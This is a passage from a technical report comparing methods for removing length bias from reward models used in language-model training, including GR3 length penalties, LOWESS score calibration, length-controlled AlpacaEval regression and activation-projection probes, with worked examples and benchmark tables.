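An answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is, so length matters only for answers that earn some reward. This argument is strongest for tasks with right and wrong answers. In chat, an answer as good as the reference already has a reward of 0.5, so the effect of length never gets close to zero. If all eight answers have the same *positive* reward, GR3's advantage also depends on length alone. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer has the maximum reward.

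They also propose a rule for choosing $\alpha$. An answer that has the highest reward in its group and average length should not end up below the group's mean after rescaling:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \geq \mathrm{mean}(\hat{R})$$

The developer measures how often this holds for each candidate $\alpha$ in a short trial run, then picks the largest value for which it holds often enough, for example at least 99.9% of the time. The final settings were 0.33 for maths and code and 0.00133 for chat, which is about 250 times smaller, even though the penalty already adjusts to the length of each prompt's answers.

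At 0.00133, an answer twice the average length loses about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. The logistic function makes this small effect grow during training. When the policy's answer scores the same as the reference, doubling its length is equivalent to losing about 0.003 points of raw reward. At a lead of 3 points the equivalent loss is about 0.03, and at a lead of 6 it is about 0.5, because a large lead leaves little bounded reward to gain. This would explain why Li and colleagues saw answers get longer at first and then shorter again. They interpret this as the policy improving in quality first and efficiency later.

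The chat experiments used Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard-Auto uses a language model to judge responses to difficult user prompts, and its scores here are not adjusted for length.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean length (tokens) | AlpacaEval score | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
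| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | |
| Before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Qwen3-8B, GR3 improved the Arena-Hard-Auto score by 15.6 points while the average length rose by 7 tokens. Plain GRPO gained slightly less and doubled the length. This is the best result for a length penalty covered here, and it is more convincing because Arena-Hard-Auto does not adjust for length, which should have favoured plain GRPO. On AlpacaEval, plain GRPO left the 4B model worse than before training.

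Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B penalises padded but correct maths answers, but this evidently didn't prevent length growth elsewhere. The responses of a policy trained against it with plain GRPO on ordinary chat prompts still became twice as long.

Li and colleagues report no chat run with a well-tuned $r - \alpha|y|$, so these results don't show that it would have done worse there. In their closest test, they subtracted a penalty only from answers whose reward exceeded a threshold. At every threshold, the policy earned less reward than one trained with plain GRPO and wrote shorter answers than the original model. They attribute this to the sudden jump in reward at the threshold, which a plain subtraction wouldn't have. A policy that can no longer gain from length may exploit another bias in the reward model, such as one towards confident wording, and neither benchmark tests for that directly.

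### Penalties that shorten reasoning

Most recent work on length penalties concerns tasks such as maths and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and reinforcement learning tends to lengthen these further. The penalties have similar formulas to those used in chat, but they are meant to reduce computation rather than correct length bias, since the checker gives a correct answer the same reward at any length. The right penalty strength therefore depends on how much accuracy a developer will give up to save tokens, whereas in chat it depends on how biased the reward model is.

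The main danger also differs. In chat, a length penalty can make a worse answer score higher than a better one. On checkable tasks, several methods prevent this by applying the penalty only to correct answers. GR3 has the same effect when rewards are 0 and 1, because a wrong answer stays at 0. The remaining risk is that the penalty cuts reasoning the model needs. When Li and colleagues limited responses to 4,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, was 32.5%, compared with 41.0% for plain GRPO. GR3 reached 44.0% with about a third fewer tokens than GRPO.

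How the penalty compares lengths within a group also matters. One earlier method penalised an answer according to how many standard deviations its length was above the group's average. On easy problems, the answers are all about equally long, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens lead to a large penalty. The model learned to skip necessary steps on easy problems while still writing at length on hard ones. On MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, its accuracy was 76.0% at a low penalty and 60.5% at a higher one. Plain GRPO reached 87.2%, and GR3, which divides an answer's length by the group's average instead, reached 88.7%.

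## Regressing length out of a trained reward model's scores

A length penalty works only if someone chooses a good penalty per token. Regression estimates that penalty from the reward model's own scores. In Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, the reward model first scores a large batch of answers. A curve fitted to those scores gives the typical score at each length, and an answer's calibrated score is its distance above or below the curve. The method needs no preference labels, no retraining and no access to the model's weights. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single CPU.

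### What the method assumes

If a score is the deserved reward plus a length bias, as before, the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \big[r^{*}(x,y_1) - r^{*}(x,y_2)\big] + \big[b(|y_1|) - b(|y_2|)\big]$$

Calibration has to estimate the second bracket and subtract it. Only the left-hand side is observable, so the method relies on the three assumptions from the start of this report.

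The first is independence. Over the whole batch, the expected gap in deserved reward is zero whatever the two lengths are:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^{*}(x_1,y_1) - r^{*}(x_2,y_2)\;\big|\;|y_1| = \ell_1,\, |y_2| = \ell_2\big] = 0$$

If this holds, the average deserved reward is the same constant $c$ at every length, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r \mid |y| = \ell\big] = c + b(\ell)$$

The left side is the average score of answers with length $\ell$, which we can compute. The constant cancels when we compare two answers, so the difference between the average scores at their lengths is the difference in their bias.

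Very few answers have exactly the same length, so the other two assumptions allow answers of nearly the same length to be used instead. Sufficient density means that the batch contains enough answers close to every length of interest. Lipschitz continuity means that the bias changes gradually with length, so that $|b(\ell_1) - b(\ell_2)|$ is never more than a fixed multiple of $|\ell_1 - \ell_2|$. A bigger batch helps with density but doesn't affect whether the independence assumption holds.

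### From local averages to LOWESS

Suppose a reward model has scored nine answers. Two of them, A (300 characters) and B (700 characters), respond to the same prompt, and B scores 0.40 higher than A.

| Length (characters) | Score | Expected score at this length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 300 (A) | 1.20 | 0.86 | +0.34 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 1.06 | −0.26 |
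| 500 | 1.30 | 1.21 | +0.09 |
| 600 | 1.50 | 1.47 | +0.03 |
| 700 (B) | 1.60 | 1.69 | −0.09 |
| 800 | 2.00 | 1.91 | +0.09 |
| 900 | 2.10 | 2.14 | −0.04 |

Local averaging is the simplest way to estimate the expected score at a given length. It takes the mean score of all answers within some distance of that length. With a distance of 150 characters, the expected score is 0.80 at A's length and 1.70 at B's. A scores 0.40 above its expected score and B scores 0.10 below, so calibration changes the preference from B to A.

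Local averaging has two weaknesses. First, the distance has to be small enough that the bias hardly changes within it but large enough to include plenty of answers, and the best compromise may differ between common and rare lengths. (Huang and colleagues used a quarter of the average length difference within pairs, and left a pair uncorrected if fewer than 10 answers fell within that distance.) Second, local averages can be inaccurate at the ends of the range. The shortest answer in the table has only longer neighbours, so its local average is 0.25, well above the 0.10 that the trend suggests.

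LOWESS, the method behind the table's third column, replaces each average with a short straight line. For each answer $i$ it works as follows:

1. Take the $q = \lceil fn \rceil$ answers closest in length, counting answer $i$ itself. Here $n$ is the size of the batch and $f$, the bandwidth, is the fraction to use. The example uses $f = 0.5$, so $q = 5$.
2. Weight each neighbour $j$ by $w_{ij} = \big(1 - (d_{ij}/d_i)^3\big)^3$, where $d_{ij}$ is the difference in length and $d_i$ is the largest such difference among the $q$ neighbours. These tricube weights fall from 1 at the same length to 0 at the edge.
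3. Fit a weighted straight line to the neighbours' scores, and read off its value at the length of answer $i$. This is the expected score.
4. After doing this for every answer, compute each residual $e_j$ (score minus expected score) and the median absolute residual $s$. Multiply the weight of answer $j$ by $\big(1 - (e_j/6s)^2\big)^2$, or by 0 if its residual is larger than $6s$. Then fit all the lines again. Huang and colleagues repeated this robustness step three times.
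5. Subtract the final expected score from the original score.

For A, the farthest of the five neighbours differ by 200 characters and get a weight of 0. The answers at 200 and 400 characters get $(1 - 0.5^3)^3 = 0.67$, and A itself gets 1. Because the neighbours are symmetric around A, the line's value there is simply the weighted average:

$$\frac{1.20 + 0.67 \times 0.40 + 0.67 \times 0.80}{1 + 0.67 + 0.67} = 0.86$$

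The same calculation for B gives 1.69. A now leads by 0.43 after the first pass, whereas B led by 0.40 before it. One robustness round then widens A's lead. A has the largest residual of the nine answers, so its weight falls to 0.31 of its previous value, and the expected score at 300 characters drops to 0.75. An answer's own score has a large effect on its expected score in a batch of nine, but a negligible one in a batch of thousands.

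Unlike a linear penalty, LOWESS can follow a bias that levels off. The fitted curve also shows the form of the bias. Huang and colleagues plotted this curve for ten reward models and found that the relationship between length and score was not linear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* criticises some earlier corrections for reducing the bias without characterising its form, but this criticism doesn't apply well to LOWESS.

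### Accuracy on RewardBench

The first test used 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard of August 2024. A RewardBench score averages a model's accuracy on four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores for all 5,970 benchmark answers, then recomputed the model's accuracy. They worried some lengths would have too few answers, so they chose a wide bandwidth of 0.9. They used the same settings for all 33 models. The length penalty in the comparison was 0.001 per character.

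The lower part of the table repeats the test with 46 policies trained by DPO, using their implicit rewards as scores.

| | Length penalty | Local averaging | LOWESS | Penalty, then LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **33 reward models** | | | | |
| Average change in score (points) | +2.18 | +2.29 | +2.93 | +3.11 |
| Largest gain | +5.97 | +8.34 | +9.01 | +9.22 |
| Largest loss | −1.76 | −2.73 | −1.03 | −1.02 |
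| Mean absolute correlation of length and score (0.293 before) | 0.209 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| **46 DPO policies used as reward models** | | | | |
| Average change in score (points) | +0.66 | +0.67 | +1.61 | +1.68 |
| Largest loss | −0.40 | −21.65 | −3.71 | −3.69 |

LOWESS improved 28 of the 33 reward models and did little harm to the other five. Strong models also gained, with the top-ranked one rising from 90.3 to 92.1 and the third from 87.9 to 91.8. Averaging the normalised scores of two reward models, another common remedy, usually helped less than calibrating one of them, unless the second model was much stronger. This is to be expected if both models favour long answers, because their average will too.

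The headline figure of 3.11 belongs to a combination that subtracts the length penalty first and then applies LOWESS. As described, the penalty shouldn't make any difference. Subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from every score lowers the slope of every local line by exactly $\alpha$, so the expected scores fall by the same amount as the scores, and the residuals and robustness weights don't change:

$$\big(r - \alpha|y|\big) - \big(\hat{r} - \alpha|y|\big) = r - \hat{r}$$

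The 0.18-point difference must therefore come from an implementation detail missing from the description. The 2.93 for LOWESS alone is the safer estimate of what calibration achieves.

Calibration's advantage over a penalty comes mostly from matching each model's scale. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths, and 0.001 worked best. When they first rescaled every model's scores to the same mean and standard deviation, the penalty's average gain rose from 2.18 to 2.75 points. This is close to LOWESS's gain, although they chose the penalty strength on the test data. Fitting a curve seems to add a few tenths of a point on this benchmark.

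The effect of a length penalty depends on the scale of a model's scores. Eurus-RM-7b's scores run from about −1,000 to 1,000, and the penalty left their correlation with length at 0.31. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had almost no length bias (−0.04), and the same penalty overcorrected it to −0.30. LOWESS brought the correlation to −0.01 for Eurus and left it at −0.04 for OffsetBias. Across all the models, LOWESS reversed more pairs when the correlation between length and score was stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A developer can therefore apply the method without first checking whether a model is biased.

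The worst failure came when local averaging lowered the score of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, a DPO policy, from 71.5 to 49.9, about the level of random guessing. Huang and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but they note that implicit rewards are noisier, partly because the starting models of some policies are unavailable, and tend to be large in absolute value. A few extreme scores among answers of similar length can shift a plain average a long way, whereas LOWESS gives them less weight. On the DPO policies, LOWESS lowered scores by at most 3.7 points, which is still more than three times its worst loss on ordinary reward models.

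LOWESS isn't very sensitive to its settings. Average gains stayed between 2.7 and 3.0 points for every bandwidth from 0.1 to 1. A wider bandwidth mainly made the results less extreme, cutting the largest loss from 2.5 points to 1.0. LOWESS also needs little data. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on random subsets of about 150 pairs, as much as on half the benchmark. With 30 pairs, it rose by 1.3 points. Local averaging gained nothing with 30 pairs and 1.7 points with half the benchmark.

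The same regression can remove the effect of any feature that a program can count. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases gained 1.86 points on average. Correcting for both this number and length gained 2.58, less than correcting for length alone. The two features probably overlap, and the joint version weights them equally when measuring distance.

### When quality depends on length

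Suppose independence fails because the deserved reward has a part $q(|y|)$ that depends on length as well as a part $u$ that doesn't, so that

$$r = u + q(|y|) + b(|y|)$$

Regressing scores on length estimates only the sum $q + b$, because scores alone can't show how much of the length effect is legitimate ($q$) and how much is bias ($b$). Subtracting the fitted curve therefore removes both and leaves $u$, the part of the score that length doesn't predict. For example, if a reward model adds 0.003 points per character and a third of that is for information people want, calibration still removes all 0.003.

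Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for particular kinds of prompt. If every prompt asked for the most concise answer possible, for example, length would clearly affect the reward an answer deserves. Their reply is a calibration constant $\gamma$ that sets how much of the estimated bias to subtract:

$$\hat{\Delta} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \gamma\,\big(\hat{r}(|y_1|) - \hat{r}(|y_2|)\big)$$

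With $\gamma = 0$ the scores stay as they were, and with $\gamma = 1$ calibration is complete. If $q$ and $b$ are proportional to each other, the value that removes $b$ and keeps $q$ is

$$\gamma = \frac{b}{q + b}$$

For the reward model above, this is 0.002/0.003, or two-thirds. If people prefer shorter answers, $q$ is negative and the right $\gamma$ is greater than 1. For example, if the bias is 0.003 and $q$ is −0.001, the right $\gamma$ is 1.5.

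The constant $\gamma$ makes the method adjustable, but choosing it requires knowing how quality depends on length. A developer could tune it on labelled pairs, but this would import whatever length preference the labels have. On RewardBench, for example, the average gain rose from 2.31 points at $\gamma = 0.6$ to 2.93 at 1 and peaked at 3.14 at 1.4, a setting that made reward models favour short answers. The largest loss for any model also grew, from 1.0 to 3.1 points.

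RewardBench favours short answers. Always choosing the shorter answer is 60% accurate over the whole benchmark and 90% accurate on the hard chat category, which counts for a quarter of the final score. A correction that moves a model towards shorter answers therefore gains points whether or not the model gets better at identifying good answers. In the earlier worked example on length balance, removing the length bonus would gain 20 points on a test set like this one and 12.5 on a balanced one.

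Part of the 2.93-point gain must come from this imbalance, but exactly how much can't be calculated from the published results, because Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for pairs with longer and shorter chosen answers. On hard chat, models with a stronger preference for length tended to gain more (rank correlation 0.76). This fits both explanations, since the most biased models would gain the most from either a real correction or a push towards short answers.

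*RewardBench* (2024) includes a subset of 95 prompts that would give a fairer test, because it was chosen to keep length roughly equal. The better answers come from Llama 2 Chat 70B and average 1,790 characters, and the worse ones come from the much weaker Guanaco 13B and average 1,774. Individual pairs can still differ a lot in length, but a bonus for long answers would be about as likely to help as to hurt.

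### One curve for every prompt

The drop in correlation from 0.293 to 0.023 is weak evidence that the bias is gone. The regression removes the pooled relationship between length and score by design, and the team measured the correlation on the same answers they had used to fit it. The pooled curve can still be wrong when comparing answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training.

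A simple prompt might have answers of 100 and 200 characters that score 2.0 and 2.5, while a difficult prompt has answers of 400 and 500 characters that score 1.0 and 1.5. The longer answer leads by 0.5 on both prompts. Because difficult prompts get longer answers and lower scores, a straight line fitted to all four points slopes downwards, by 0.25 points per 100 characters. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation between length and score, but it worsens the bias that matters, which is the longer answer's lead within each prompt, from 0.5 to 0.75.

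A simple remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting. In the example, this gives the correct slope of 0.5 points per 100 characters and makes the calibrated scores within each prompt equal. With two answers per prompt, this is equivalent to regressing the difference in score on the difference in length. Huang and colleagues did this when they calibrated GPT-4's pairwise judgements, but they used the pooled fit for reward models.

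Gameability is a better check because it compares answers by the same language model to the same prompts. Huang and colleagues measured it in their second test, on AlpacaEval. They took the leaderboard's answers from 184 language models, about 150,000 in all, and scored them with the eight reward models they had found highly gameable. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between each answer's score and the score of a baseline model's answer into a probability of winning. A language model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the language models are ranked by win rate.

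The table shows results averaged over the eight reward models. The length-controlled regression is the one from AlpacaEval, applied to the same scores. The first four rows are rank correlations with existing leaderboards.

| | Original scores | Length penalty | Length-controlled regression | LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 as judge, adjusted for length) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
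| Chatbot Arena, early 2024 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gameability | 30% | 21% | 13% | 10% |

LOWESS reduced gameability by two-thirds, and gameability fell for every reward model. On these prompts, the pooled curve evidently removed most of the length bias between answers to the same prompt. AlpacaEval is a favourable case because all 184 models answered every prompt, so each prompt had both short and long answers.

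The rank correlations are harder to interpret. LOWESS greatly improved correlation with the two leaderboards that adjust for length and with the early Arena ranking, which covers fewer models. Correlation with the larger August ranking, which reflects people's unadjusted votes, rose by only about 0.01 on average and fell for two reward models. One of them, BTRM-Qwen2-7B, fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Both models improved, however, against the length-adjusted version of the same votes.

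Arena voters apparently favored longer answers somewhat, and calibration removed the corresponding effect of length from the reward models' scores. If voters valued the extra content, the unadjusted ranking is the better target and calibration achieved almost nothing. If long answers merely impressed them, the adjusted ranking is better and the gain is substantial. Choosing between these cases again depends on the independence assumption, which human votes can't test because it is unclear whether the votes themselves are biased toward length.

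A fixed length penalty did worst on the reward models whose score scales it fitted worst. It left Eurus-RM-7b's ranking practically unchanged and cut internlm2-7b-reward's correlation with the August votes from 0.91 to 0.64. The same penalty was much more useful on RewardBench, where 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters. On AlpacaEval fewer than 40% do, so the penalty is typically larger. Applying the penalty before LOWESS also raised average gameability here from 10% to 18%. By the algebra above, LOWESS should give identical results with or without the penalty, so the combination is best avoided until someone explains the difference.

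### The regression behind length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* also removes length by regression, but it corrects the results of an evaluation and not the scores of individual answers. The question it answers is what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For an evaluated model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, its logistic regression has the form

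$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{\mathrm{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,h_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for each model's general quality, $h_x$ for the prompt's difficulty, and $\psi$ for how strongly that difficulty affects each model. The middle term is the effect of length, which the adjusted win rate leaves out. Dividing the length differences by their standard deviation (sd) puts them on a common scale, and the tanh function makes very large differences count for little more than large ones.

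The separate terms for models and prompts protect against the main weakness of post-hoc calibration. If the best language models write long answers, LOWESS attributes their high scores to length. In the AlpacaEval regression, $\theta_m$ can account for a model's quality, while the length term captures how much better the same model does on prompts where its answers are longer. In practice this advantage was small. LOWESS matched the length-controlled regression on all three Arena rankings in the table without using information about which model wrote each answer. The two methods were also close when Huang and colleagues calibrated GPT-4's judgements, with correlations to the early Arena ranking of 0.974 and 0.975.

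Because of its model and prompt terms, the regression requires the model and prompt behind every answer, and many answers for each. Leaderboards have this information, but it isn't available when a reward model scores a new answer to a new prompt, so this regression can't supply calibrated rewards for training in general.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* also exposes a weakness that LOWESS probably shares. The paper tests an attack that cuts GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about equally long. The true win rate was 3.7%, but because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Discouraging large values of $\phi$ during fitting lowered this to 12.2%, with almost no effect on models that weren't gaming the metric. A simpler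 correction, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers, was far easier to game, with a gain of about 41 points.

LOWESS calibration compares an answer's reward only with those of answers of similar length, so it can remove real differences in quality between short and long answers. Suppose one-line answers are usually useless and score −3 on average, while answers of normal length average 1. Calibration then raises every one-line answer by 4 points relative to normal ones, so a typical useless one-line answer gets the same reward as a typical good answer of normal length. A policy could learn to exploit this. The LOWESS curve is most reliable when the batch includes both good and bad answers at every length, which tends to happen when they all come from the same capable model.

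### Training policies on calibrated scores

The third test met that condition. Huang and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with five answers to each from the policy they were about to train. A reward model scored all of the roughly 300,000 answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. Calibration changed only which answers were chosen and rejected. The test combined two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, with two reward models, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 and GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg.

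The win rates below are length-controlled rates from AlpacaEval 2, and the lengths are averages on the same prompts. The last group is the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, maths, reasoning and instruction following.

| | Before DPO | Original reward | Length penalty | LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length-controlled win rate (%)** | | | | |
| Llama + FsfairX | 23.9 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
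| Llama + GRM | 23.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma + FsfairX | 47.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma + GRM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| **Mean answer length (characters)** | | | | |
| Llama + FsfairX | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama + GRM | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,996 | 1,858 |
| Gemma + FsfairX | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma + GRM | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |
| **Average of eight benchmarks** | | | | |
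| Llama + FsfairX | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama + GRM | 62.7 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma + FsfairX | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemma + GRM | 63.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

LOWESS had the best win rate in all four combinations, 7 to 10 points above the original reward. The plain penalty achieved most of that gain, scoring 1.4 to 4.2 points below LOWESS. A penalty of 0.001 per character worked better on this task than on the AlpacaEval rankings, partly because answers from the same model tend to have similar lengths. About 80% of the pairs differed by less than 600 characters.

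After DPO with calibrated rewards, Llama's answers were about 5% shorter than before, while Gemma's were 17–18% longer. The length penalty made Gemma's answers slightly shorter than before DPO. The calibrated Gemma policies still had higher win rates, so the extra length may have been worthwhile. That would fit the aim of removing only the average effect of length, so that an unusually good long answer can still win.

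DPO lowered the benchmark average in every run, and both corrections recovered part of the loss. On Gemma with GRM, for example, the average fell 8.4 points with the original reward and 5.4 with the calibrated one. Selecting pairs by length apparently hurt benchmark scores somewhat, in addition to making responses longer. Most of the loss on Gemma remained after correction, and Huang and colleagues suspect the higher learning rate they used for that model was the cause.

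They also trained policies with weaker calibration. For Llama with FsfairX, the win rate rose from 41.8% at $\gamma = 0$ to 46.4% at 0.4 and 51.4% at 1, as the average length fell from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. The Gemma runs were less regular. With FsfairX at $\gamma = 0.4$, answers were longer than with no calibration (2,570 characters against 2,365) and the win rate was no better. Full calibration ($\gamma = 1$) gave the best win rate in all four combinations, but they tested no higher value, so a stronger correction might have done better.

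Only length-controlled win rates are available for these policies, so it is unclear whether the shorter answers would also have won more often without the length adjustment, as they did for the policies trained on *RRM*'s augmented data.

DPO is the easiest setting for this method because every answer exists before training starts, so one fit covers them all. Under PPO or GRPO, a developer would have to refit the curve as the policy's answers change, for example on a running window of recent ones. This is practical because LOWESS needs few answers, but each refit would again treat answers of every length as equally good on average, even after the policy had learned to use extra length well.

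## Removing length from a reward model's internal activations

LOWESS calibration works from scores alone, so it subtracts the same amount from every answer of a given length. A developer who has the reward model's weights can instead change its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a prompt and an answer. A final linear layer, the reward head, turns the last of these lists into a score. If length leaves a recognisable pattern in the activations, the developer can remove that pattern before the model computes the score, without retraining.

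### Finding a direction and projecting it out

Fein and colleagues use a linear probe, which is a direction in activation space that tracks one feature. To find the direction for length, they take correct answers to maths questions in a concise and a padded version and record the final-layer activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token of each. The probe is the difference between the two group averages, scaled to length 1:

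$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{padded}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{concise}}}{\left\|\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{padded}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{concise}}\right\|}$$

To correct a new answer's score, they subtract the part of its activation that lies along the probe, an operation known as null-space projection:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

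The strength $\alpha$ is 1 in all the length experiments, which removes that part completely.

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1) for concise correct answers and (5, 5) for padded ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its magnitude, 5, gives $\mathbf{p} = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose also that the reward is the first number minus the second.

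| Answer | Activation | Part along $\mathbf{p}$ | Activation after projection | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.80, −0.60) | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| Padded, correct | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.0 | 1.40 |
| Incorrect | (1.5, 1) | 1.7 | (0.48, −0.36) | 0.5 | 0.84 |

Before the correction, this model ranks the incorrect answer above the padded correct one. Afterwards, it gives both correct answers the same score and ranks the incorrect one below them.

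With a linear reward head with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the effect on the score is

$$r(\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}}) = r(\mathbf{h}) - \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})$$

The factor $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}$ is the number of reward points that one unit along the length direction adds. It is −0.2 in the example, so the correction adds points back to padded answers. In a model that favours padding, the factor is positive and the same formula subtracts points from them. The developer doesn't have to know the sign beforehand, as they would with a length penalty.

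At $\alpha = 1$, the correction makes the two groups' average scores equal on the data used to build the probe, because the difference between their average activations lies entirely along $\mathbf{p}$. This equality isn't guaranteed for individual pairs or other kinds of answer.

### Padded maths answers before and after

The main test is the GSM8K comparison described at the start of this report. A reward model should rank a correct answer above an incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each question 100 times, and Fein and colleagues sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. Llama then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer.

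The gap in the table is accuracy with padded answers minus accuracy with concise ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the three Skywork models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

| | Concise correct answer: before → after | Padded correct answer: before → after | Gap: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 |
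| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong answer to a padded correct one 44% of the time, compared with 19% when the correct answer was concise. This is the clearest evidence that current reward models can overcorrect for length. Data curation against verbosity is a plausible cause, but Fein and colleagues compared finished models and didn't vary the curation alone.

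The projection lowered DeBERTa's accuracy from 83.7% to 46.6% by removing an advantage unrelated to maths. The model was at chance on concise answers, so it apparently couldn't tell right from wrong. It got the padded pairs right because the correct answer was about 2.6 times as long as the incorrect one.

The correction improved Skywork-Llama-8B the least, by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy can differ even when average scores are equal, because if the scores of padded answers vary more, more of them will fall below an incorrect answer. Some of the remaining penalty would also be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes.

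### Accuracy and length on other prompts

A direction learned from maths answers could also carry information that matters in other domains, so Fein and colleagues applied the same maths probe to RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat. The correlations below are pooled Spearman correlations.

| | Accuracy: before → after | Correlation of length and reward: before → after |
|---|---|---|
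| DeBERTa | 26.4% → 24.2% | 0.611 → 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% → 77.9% | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% → 89.5% | 0.267 → 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% → 85.4% | 0.296 → 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% → 69.0% | 0.465 → 0.496 |

Average accuracy fell by less than a point, and every model passed a test for being no more than five points worse. That margin is generous, since it is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The two strongest models lost no accuracy, but AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points.

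The correlation almost vanished for DeBERTa and rose for the other four models, though only the rise for AllenAI-Llama-8B was clearly significant. The value for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.305, may be a misprint, because it lies outside its confidence interval of 0.256 to 0.298. If the correct value is the middle of that interval, 0.277, the correlation hardly changed. Fein and colleagues expected a rise in the other four models because the probe had found a penalty on long answers in them, and removing it should help long answers.

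This is consistent, but it doesn't show that the change was an improvement. On ordinary prompts, these models' scores already rose with length, and the correction strengthened that relationship. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers also shrank from 2.81 to 2.49 points. Fein and colleagues interpret the smaller gaps as a sign that the projection removed spurious signals, but given the lower accuracy, it could equally have removed some useful information.

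The team then tested best-of-64 selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. The correlations here are calculated within each prompt, and the win rates compare the corrected model's picks with the uncorrected model's.

| | AlpacaEval: correlation | AlpacaEval: length-controlled win rate | GSM8K: correlation | GSM8K: accuracy of the picks |
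|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9% → 71.9% |
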